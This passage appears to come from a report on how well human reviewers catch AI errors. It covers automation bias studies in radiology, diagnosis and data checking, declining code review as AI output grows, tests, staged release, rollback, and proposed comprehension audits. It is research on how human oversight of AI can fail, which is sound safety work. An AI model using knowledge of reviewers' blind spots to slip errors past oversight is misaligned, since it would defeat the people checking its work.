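The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Even they gave the right rating less than half the time when the advice was wrong. But all 27 radiologists had advice throughout, so the results don't show how many of those 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly without it.

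In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from England's breast screening service judge 60 cases without AI, then judge the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

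Readers did better, however, when the AI raised false alarms. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, even though the AI had marked something on each of their scans. The AI's low scores for these marks may have reassured readers. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI marked three areas on a normal mammogram but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it.

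A simpler explanation for both changes is that the readers, who always worked without AI first, might have called back fewer women for further tests the second time. That would reduce both false alarms and cancers found, whatever the AI suggested. Eye tracking gives some support to automation bias, since readers paused on slightly fewer spots per second when the AI had missed the cancer (0.44 instead of 0.47). But such a small change may not explain so large a fall in detection.

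In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. They read some scans with AI and some without in each of two sessions, which avoided the problem of order. The AI, a commercial product, had raised false alarms on half of the scans. The table shows how often each group was certain that there was no aneurysm where the AI had wrongly marked one.

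| Radiologists | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (3 people) | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced (3) | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced (3) | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

With AI, the inexperienced readers recommended follow-up scans for 21 of the 30 false findings, compared with 9 without it. But they also benefited most from the software, which raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%.

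Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a less accurate AI in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They trained an AI to find injuries on X-rays of arms and hands. It had performed well in development but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a real hospital. Fifty-four students and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, each judged three examinations before and after seeing the AI's output. The feedback improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. It also didn't improve students' accuracy when the patient had an injury.

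### Doctors working from written cases

Chatbots present their errors in fluent explanations, which might make the errors harder to notice. A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

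Three doctors scored the answers for diagnosis, reasoning and proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from. Participants given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Participants could have ignored the recommendations, but about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

These averages understate the harm from the errors, because half of the second group's advice was sound. That group's leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the group with error-free advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped, but doctors were still vulnerable to flawed advice after 20 hours of it.

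Junior doctors did worse in a simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents in Turkey read 15 invented reports of breast scans and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan in a few months. Each report included an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Each resident saw one version of each case, with either a sensible estimate or one typically off by about 40 percentage points.

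Junior residents chose correctly 77.3% of the time when the estimates were sensible, but only 45.3% of the time when they were misleading. Among senior residents, all of whom had completed a placement in breast imaging, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.3%. The seniors rated their confidence in the misleading estimates at 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the juniors, so the seniors had recognized that something was wrong.

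These seniors had far less experience than the readers in Taib and colleagues' study, who missed most of the cancers that the AI missed. The tasks may explain the difference in results. A trained doctor can see that a written report describing an alarming lump contradicts an AI estimate of low risk, but someone reading a mammogram has to find the lump first.

### When the answer is on the page

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers a task in which the evidence was always in view. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a sentence that gave the company's greenhouse gas emissions for a certain year "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They scored workers on seven of the tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

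| Type of error | Share of errors that people caught |
|---|---|
| A wrong digit | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts as emissions | 31% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. People could catch a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but to catch a broken rule they had to understand the rule and see that it applied. AI reviewers had similar trouble with specialist rules in Zietsman's experiments. People also spent about as long on tables with wrong figures (54 seconds) as on tables with correct ones (55 seconds), so the errors didn't generally make them look harder.

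*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%.

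Those percentages understate how easily both groups were misled, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Even these rates include people whose first answer was wrong, so they had no right answer to give up. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, wrong advice led cadets to abandon roughly 11% of their right answers and the public roughly 35%.

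Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also better at the task. The public's score of 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The public also took part in 2022, while the cadets took part in 2025, when people knew more about AI's mistakes. A clear difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the adjustment couldn't correct for everything else that separates West Point cadets from other young people.

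### What helps people notice

Experience usually helps people notice when the AI is wrong. It helped in the studies by Dratsch, Kim and Dusunceli Atman and their colleagues, but each group had only three to eleven people. In the study by Taib and colleagues, long experience wasn't enough when the AI missed something hard to see.

Time pressure seems to make mistakes larger rather than more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI's estimates. The experts had limited time for half of the images. In 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time limits didn't raise that rate, but they moved the experts' estimates closer to the AI's, so the wrong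 estimates were further from the truth.

The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was right. It is easy to misread as the share of wrong advice that experts accepted. Suppose the AI was wrong on 20 images out of 100, and the experts alone would have got 14 of those 20 right. If the AI's advice led them to get 7 of those 14 wrong, it misled them half the time, even though 7 is only 7% of all the images. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%, which are just as easy to misread.

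Explanations have mixed effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was wrong.

| What the radiologists saw | Matched the wrong diagnosis |
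|---|---|
| A single diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% to 31% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 63% to 80% matched the first |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, 12 percentage points above those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors find the AI's errors. But these radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation, so the gain probably came more from accepting correct diagnoses than from rejecting wrong ones. The list of five possible diagnoses was meant to encourage doctors to consider alternatives, yet radiologists who saw it accepted wrong diagnoses most often. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so a few persuasive mistakes could account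 for much of the difference between formats.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation. This supports Green's proposal that reviewers make a preliminary decision first. Doing so could take considerably longer, since Kim and colleagues found that AI cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds when readers looked at its marks first.

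Warnings can help if they appear on the right cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six invented cases and advice from a newer version of ChatGPT. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

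The lights came from three other language models that rated each recommendation. Since the researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, the other models had a good chance of spotting them. The lights would be less useful against an error that all the models tend to make, because a false green light could make doctors trust the wrong recommendation more.

The experiments here give little evidence that holding people accountable for the result helps, though Dratsch recommends it in the RSNA press release. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, and it made no difference, though the bonus was less than a pound. Fear of blame can even strengthen automation bias, because a radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI leaves a record of having ignored a warning. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled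 to follow up an AI's finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers' attitudes toward AI mattered more than money. Some of the workers had answered questions about AI a week before the task. Those who disliked AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make significantly more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Reviewers can therefore miss a larger share of errors when the AI is more accurate. The more accurate AI may still be safer overall because it makes fewer errors, but a developer can't assume that a detection rate measured on an older, less accurate model will hold for a new one.

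Reviewers miss an AI's errors partly because they get bored, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators, and partly because deferring to a very accurate AI is often sensible. Suppose a reviewer objects to 70% of an AI's wrong answers and mistakenly objects to 5% of its right ones.

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Justified objections per 1,000 answers | Mistaken objections per 1,000 answers | Share of objections that are justified |
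|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 35 | 86% |
| 1% | 7 | about 50 | 12% |

Reviewers are usually right when they object to a weaker AI, but when they object to a better one, they repeatedly find that it was right and may reasonably start to object less. Each remaining error is then more likely to get through.

When an AI screens for disease, its false alarms can far outnumber the cases it misses. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. If an AI finds 95% of aneurysms and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, then 1,000 scans will produce about 98 false alarms and one missed aneurysm. Radiologists therefore get constant practice at dismissing false alarms but almost none at finding aneurysms the AI missed. Many of the people who read scans in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss as little as possible, and showed little concern about aneurysms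 it might overlook.

A sudden change in the AI is especially dangerous for people who have learned to trust it. Hall quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), who warns that even experienced colleagues might not notice when an update to the AI or the X-ray machine makes the results worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test the AI on cases from its own patients instead of relying on radiologists to notice.

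Trust doesn't always form quickly. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all incorrect for the other half, and this had no clear effect on how they judged the rest. But seeing three examples is very different from seeing months of nearly perfect answers. None of the experiments described here tested people on an AI that was wrong only 1% of the time. Researchers would need to show each person thousands of answers to measure a detection rate at that level, so most of them make the AI wrong more often.

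### Rejecting advice that is right

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

People reject correct advice in calmer conditions too. One table in Beck and colleagues' experiment came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% of workers accepted it. Most rejected it because of the same lack of knowledge that let wrong figures through.

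Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which some doctors had access to GPT-4 and others only to their usual reference sources. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have rejected its good answers, and others may not have asked it the right question. Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, people distrusted algorithms even after learning that the algorithms were more accurate, and that this distrust is strongest among highly trained experts.

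Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably much too high. It is based on about as many rounds as the design would produce if every easy round with AI advice were counted, and only around half of those had correct advice. Most people who "rejected" correct advice had therefore probably already given the same answer and had no reason to change it.

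Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can help or harm, depending on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a warning leads the reviewer from the earlier example to object to 80% of wrong answers instead of 70%, but also to 10% of right ones instead of 5%. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, the reviewer would make 30 more justified objections and 35 more mistaken ones per 1,000 answers, which could be worthwhile if missed errors are more serious than false alarms. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer would catch only one more error per 1,000 answers and make about 50 more mistaken objections.

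The sceptical workers were more accurate overall, but four of the seven scored figures in the experiment were wrong. With a more reliable AI, the correct figures they rejected would have outweighed the errors they caught.

A mistaken objection does little harm if it only leads to a second look. A clerk who wrongly doubts a payment can open the invoice and approve it a minute later. The mistake is more serious when the reviewer's decision replaces the AI's and nobody checks again, or when a second look requires a biopsy.

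People are also poor judges of whether the AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that they noticed it had changed their minds but couldn't tell whether the change was for the better. So a company can't replace a test of how well reviewers resist bad advice with a survey that asks them.

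### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Real reviewers may do better than these experiments suggest. A hospital radiologist can often look at earlier scans or ask a colleague, and knows that a patient's health depends on the answer. Researchers also tend to choose difficult cases. Working without AI, Taib and colleagues' readers correctly cleared only 21% of the healthy women in the false-alarm group, so these scans were not typical. Most of those readers had little experience with AI support and might learn its weaknesses over time.

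Planted errors can be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. A senior doctor may easily notice an estimate that is 40 percentage points off, while a chatbot's recommendation that a researcher has carefully altered may be more misleading than the model's own mistakes. The experiments with real AI errors avoid this problem, and people still accepted many of those errors.

There are also reasons to expect people to notice fewer errors in daily work than in experiments. In the experiments that report an error rate, the AI was wrong at least a fifth of the time, so attentive people had many chances to become suspicious. Trust fell during Rainey and colleagues' study, in which the AI was wrong on 9 of 21 examinations. Participants also know that researchers are watching, even when, as in Kim and colleagues' study, they don't know what the study is about. Most sessions are short, and someone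 who checks ten tables carefully might be less careful by the ten-thousandth.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical studies, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs and can't establish how large or lasting the effects are. This is a good reason not to treat 19.8%, or any other single figure, as a constant. The direction of the effect is better supported, since radiologists, radiographers, pathologists, general doctors and aircraft spotters did worse in experiments when given wrong advice.

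Most of the AI systems in these experiments are now old. If newer models mostly avoid wrong digits and obvious contradictions, a larger share of their remaining errors will be the kind people caught least often, answers that look right to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

### What detection rates the evidence supports

The table converts the results into the terms that chemical engineers use for safeguards. For instance, a reviewer who corrects half of the errors reduces their number by a factor of 2. The calculation leaves out any new errors that reviewers introduce.

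| Reviewers and task | Wrong advice corrected | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced radiologists rating mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 20% to 25% | 1.3 times |
| Very experienced radiologists on the same task | 46% | 1.8 times |
| Experienced readers looking for cancers the AI missed (Taib and colleagues) | 39% | 1.6 times |
| Junior residents using written reports (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 45% | 1.8 times |
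| Senior residents on the same task | 89% | 9 times |
| AI-trained doctors diagnosing written cases | about 62% | 2.6 times |
| Online workers checking for wrong digits or misplaced figures (Beck and colleagues) | 77% to 82% | 4 to 6 times |
| Online workers checking for broken rules | 31% | 1.4 times |

No group reached 90% correct decisions, which is the car industry's threshold for its middle controllability class and the usual ceiling for operators in chemical plants. The senior residents came closest, with 67 correct decisions out of 75. Allowing only for chance, their true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%, and the range should be wider because only ten people made all 75 decisions.

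For difficult judgments about images, a developer with no data on its own reviewers would have little basis for assuming that they correct more than half of the AI's errors. Around 80% is reasonable when reviewers only need to compare the AI's answer with a source in front of them, as a clerk does with an invoice. That figure doesn't apply to a clerk who approves the batch without opening the invoices, and it falls to about a third of errors when the amounts match but the payment breaks a rule that the clerk doesn't fully understand.

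## Can reviewers keep up with AI-written code?

In code review, another programmer reads a proposed change (a pull request) and asks for corrections until someone rejects the change or *merges* it into the shared program.

AI can write code faster than people can read it, and even skilled reviewers can't catch errors in code they have no time to read. This weakens the case for giving programming a controllability credit, which otherwise looks strong because the reviewers are experts, have the code in front of them, and can run it or refuse it.

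The most impressive figures for code review come from a much slower process than today's. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) traces code review back to the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, in which a trained moderator led a small team through the code with a checklist. Fagan reported that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began. From the 1990s, programmers gradually replaced these meetings with lighter reviews that one person can do alone. Fagan's figure is therefore weak evidence of how many errors someone catches when approving twenty pull requests between other tasks.

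Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code exaggerate the gain in productivity, but they are a fair measure of how much there is to review. If reviewing one engineer's code took a colleague an hour a day in 2024, reviewing eight times as much at the same pace would take eight hours. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

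### When output triples

Suppose a team has 60 hours a week for code review, and a careful review takes half an hour. The team can review 120 changes a week, and its programmers submit that many. One change in ten contains a serious error, and careful review catches three-quarters of these, so each week the reviewers catch 9 of the 12 serious errors and miss 3.

The programmers then start using AI agents and submit 360 changes a week. The error rate and the reviewers' hours stay the same. If the reviewers still read every change carefully, the queue grows by 240 changes a week. After four weeks, 960 changes are waiting, and a new one waits eight weeks for review. Few companies would accept that, so the reviewers have to skip some changes or read faster.

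| How reviewers spend their 60 hours | Errors caught per week | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 30 minutes on each of 120 changes | 9 of 12 | 3 |
| After: 30 minutes on a random third of 360 changes | 9 of 36 | 27 |
| After: 10 minutes on every change, if that catches 40% of errors | about 14 of 36 | about 22 |
| After: 30 minutes on the riskiest third, if it contains two-thirds of the errors | 18 of 36 | 18 |

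Output has tripled, but six to nine times as many errors get through because reviewers also catch a smaller share of them. If reviewers read a random third of the changes, the company could keep the number of missed errors at 3 only by reducing the share of changes with an error from 10% to about 1.1%. A company that accepted weaker evidence about its coding agent because reviewers caught 75% of errors would now need much stronger evidence.

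Reading the riskiest third works best here, but the reviewers have to know which third that is.

### What happened in open-source projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured how review changed in public AI projects, using 2,135 code repositories from 224 organizations. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

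Output nearly tripled, as in the example. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. The increase was 202% among contributors whose work showed traces of AI and 132% among those whose work showed none. Many AI tools leave no trace, so some contributors in the second group probably used AI too.

The table shows what the reviewers did. Inline comments are comments that a person attaches to particular lines of code. The comment figures cover only changes that somebody reviewed.

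| Who submitted the change | Share reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Share reviewed, June 2026 | Inline comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Inline comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| Accounts with very high output | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People reviewed about as many of the ordinary changes as before, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line. The decline was nearly as large for code without any sign of AI. The same thing happened in the 332 repositories that were active throughout, so new projects joining the sample don't explain the decline.

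The decline in comments per line seems to reflect the same attention spread over more code, and the monthly totals partly support this. Excluding accounts with very high output, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in an average month of early 2024, but on nearly five times as much code. The average reviewed change also grew from roughly 370 lines to 640, while comments per change fell only from about 1.5 to 1.1, so larger changes account for much of the decline per line. The count also includes automatically generated files that nobody needs to read closely, which may account for some of the extra lines.

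Bodkin and colleagues did not count the errors that reviewers missed. They cite earlier research in which more participation in review was associated with fewer defects after release. The drop in comments is therefore a reason to doubt that an old detection rate still holds, but it is not enough to calculate a new one.

People typically reviewed AI-written changes about 8 percentage points less often than other changes. But when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each project by its number of active contributors instead of its number of pull requests, the gap disappeared, and the review rate for June 2026 was 78% for both kinds of change. The gap therefore seems to come from projects that merge a lot of AI-written code with little review, rather than from a general habit of reviewing AI code less.

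The review rate for changes from accounts with very high output, which Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators", fell below 30% in 2026. This does not necessarily mean that people are running fleets of AI agents without supervision, because the category includes any account that merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter of the study, whether or not it used AI. Thirteen such accounts were already active in early 2024. In the repositories that were active throughout, the median review rate for these accounts was 40%. More clearly, these accounts matter more than they used to, since their share of merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%.

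*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of public pull requests written by coding agents became more common. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of them without human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that such trends can reverse under equally defensible methods. In 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the one who had asked the agent to write it, while 22% of human-written ones were self-reviewed. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they don't. For a controllability credit, not counting them is safer. They know what the code was meant to do, but if their instructions were wrong, they are likely to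 overlook the same mistake in the result.

### What happened inside companies

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 24 programmers at one large software company and 2,590 survey responses from the summer of 2026. Among respondents who had worked as programmers before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. These respondents also compared how often they ran into particular problems.

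| Problem | Happens more often now | Happens less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The description left out needed context | 20% | 47% |

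The last row shows an improvement, perhaps because AI now writes many of the descriptions. According to the other rows, reviewers have more to read and less time to read it, and authors can't always help them.

It has also become harder to tell which changes are risky. Reviewers used to read a change less closely if its author's code usually worked. One programmer told Newman and colleagues that every pull request now needs the scrutiny an intern's code would get, because nobody knows how closely the author looked at what the AI wrote. This undermines the best strategy in the example, which is to read only the riskiest third.

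About 82% of these programmers had used AI to review code, and among those asked, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% the speed. But those who used AI for review were slightly more likely than the others to report difficulty keeping up. This may be because some turned to AI when they were already overloaded. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that reviews could take up eight hours a day. AI review may still help, but a company can't assume that buying it will let reviewers keep up with the volume of code.

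AI may also direct reviewers' attention to less important errors. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI assistance raised a larger number of minor issues but found no additional serious defects. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

These are all opinions from people at one company, and only about 9% of those invited responded. People who were struggling may have been more eager to reply, or too busy to reply. The survey also records what reviewers find difficult but doesn't measure how many errors they miss.

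Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses records from companies' own systems instead. Faros sells software for tracking engineering work, so it has a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Its data cover 22,000 developers. For each team, it compared the two quarters in which the fewest people used AI with the two in which the most did:

- The median time that pull requests spent in review rose by 441%.
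- Merges without any review, by a person or an AI, rose by 31%.
- Incidents in live systems, such as outages, rose by 243% per pull request.

These comparisons can't show that AI was the cause, because much else can change in a company over two years. The 243% rise in incidents per pull request is also hard to reconcile with Faros's other figures. Faros reports that monthly incidents rose by 58% and that each developer merged 16% more pull requests. If the number of developers stayed constant, incidents per pull request would have risen by only about 36%. The figures may come from different sets of companies. The longer review times fit what the programmers in Newman and colleagues' study described, but the 243% figure is not reliable enough to use in a safety case.

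### Tests, staged release and rollback

People who favor a credit can reply that review is only one chance to catch an error. A company can run automated tests on a change before merging it. It can then give the new version to a small share of users and watch for problems (a staged release), and return to the previous version if something goes wrong (a rollback). Controllability includes any correction before harm occurs, so all of these should count.

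Some companies already depend on such safeguards. Newman and colleagues quote StrongDM's instructions to its coding agents, which forbid any human review of code. By contrast, the Debian project, which maintains a widely used operating system, requires a person to review every change.

The reply is persuasive for many errors. If a change puts a button in the wrong place, a test or the first few hundred users will probably reveal it, and the company can undo it within minutes. But later safeguards don't fully offset the increase in volume. Even if they stopped 90% of the errors that get past review, harmful errors in the earlier example would rise from 0.3 a week to 2.7 if reviewers read a random third of the changes. The actual number could be higher, because tests often miss the same errors that a hurried reviewer misses.

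In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not detect, and participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

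Almost everyone made some effort. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Most failed attempts failed because the participant never tried an input that exposed the defect, so showing people what the tests leave out would help more than asking them to check more.

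Passing tests may make people less careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible test failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

The researchers put the defects in the code themselves, so the experiment can't show how often real AI-written code contains such defects. Most participants were intermediate programmers. The seven advanced ones fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a company would learn little from an average across all its code.

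Staged release can catch errors that no one thought to test for, but it works best for common ones. Suppose a service with a million users gives a new version to 10,000 of them. An error that affects one user in 20 will hit about 500 people, and the company will probably notice. An error that affects one in 20,000 has a 61% chance of hitting nobody in the trial group, but it will hit about 50 people after the full release. The company must also recognize the problem. Users complain when a page won't load, but they may not notice a small mistake in their bill.

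One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written change to an email product that fixed the intended problem but introduced a fault in the view people use nearly all the time to read their mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the change. A fault in such a heavily used view is easy to spot in a staged release, but the same mistake in a feature that people use once a year could go unnoticed for months.

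Rolling back a change restores the earlier version of the program, but it doesn't undo what the program has already done. It doesn't retrieve private data sent to the wrong customer, and deleted records can be recovered only if the company kept a copy. Larger changes are also harder to roll back, because other programmers are more likely to have built on some part of them. Faros reports that the average pull request grew by 51% as teams adopted AI.

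The code that AI companies use to train their models is an especially difficult case. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a company may have to retrain a model affected by a flaw in this code, and may never detect the flaw at all. Tests and rollback should therefore count for more in assuring a website than in assuring the code that trains an AI.

### Audits of whether people understand the code

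Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for the companies that build the most advanced AI. These audits test the people responsible for a piece of work, not the work itself.

Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team. They call the team to a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, at short enough notice to make cramming difficult. Team members have to explain, without asking an AI, how the work is designed, what the code does and how it can fail. At least one of them must know the answer to each important question. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows.

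If the team fails, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the company withdraws the unit's permission to release anything and rolls back the affected releases.

In one of the paper's invented examples, an auditor examines a system that a team built mostly with AI, with other programmers reviewing every pull request. The system trains many versions of a model and automatically promotes the one with the best score. The team leader says that it ignores runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished version could therefore outscore finished ones on tests that were never run on it, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened.

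The audits themselves require a modest amount of work. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting training and access. If a tenth of all contributions would fail an audit, auditing 22 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. At the same number of hours per audit, these would take about 4,100 hours of auditors' time, or a year's work for two full-time auditors. A leading AI company can afford this, although people with the necessary expertise are scarce.

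Delay could cost far more, because a failed audit can hold up a major release over code that works, while competitors carry on. Managers would have a strong reason to press for lenient grades, which is why Bodkin and colleagues want external auditors and, eventually, a legal requirement. No company has tried the audits yet, so nobody knows how often teams would fail or whether two auditors would agree on a grade.

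If a company's teams produce 1,000 contributions in three months, 22 audits cover only about 2% of them. That is enough to reveal that understanding has broken down across the company, but the audits will probably miss any particular flawed contribution.

Passing doesn't prove that a team catches errors, either. In the paper's other invented example, an engineer reruns a test after an odd result and reports only the second run. The engineer can't justify omitting the first run but still passes, because the audit tests understanding, not scientific judgment. A pass is therefore weak grounds for a controllability credit, and the company would still need to plant errors to find out how many its reviewers catch. A failure is much more informative, because people who can't explain what their code is supposed to do have little chance of noticing when it does something else. The company should then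 stop counting on them to correct it.

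## Does a doctor's review make medical AI safe enough?

American law already regulates some medical AI less strictly because doctors can review its advice. If a program only advises doctors, and they can check the reasons for its advice, its developer may be able to sell it without first showing a regulator that the advice is usually right.

The share of errors that doctors catch depends heavily on the task, even though they have years of training and are usually responsible for the result. Human review removed nearly nine-tenths of the significant errors in one set of dictated notes. In an experiment, doctors corrected only a third of the faulty messages that an AI had drafted for patients.

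### Software that a doctor can check

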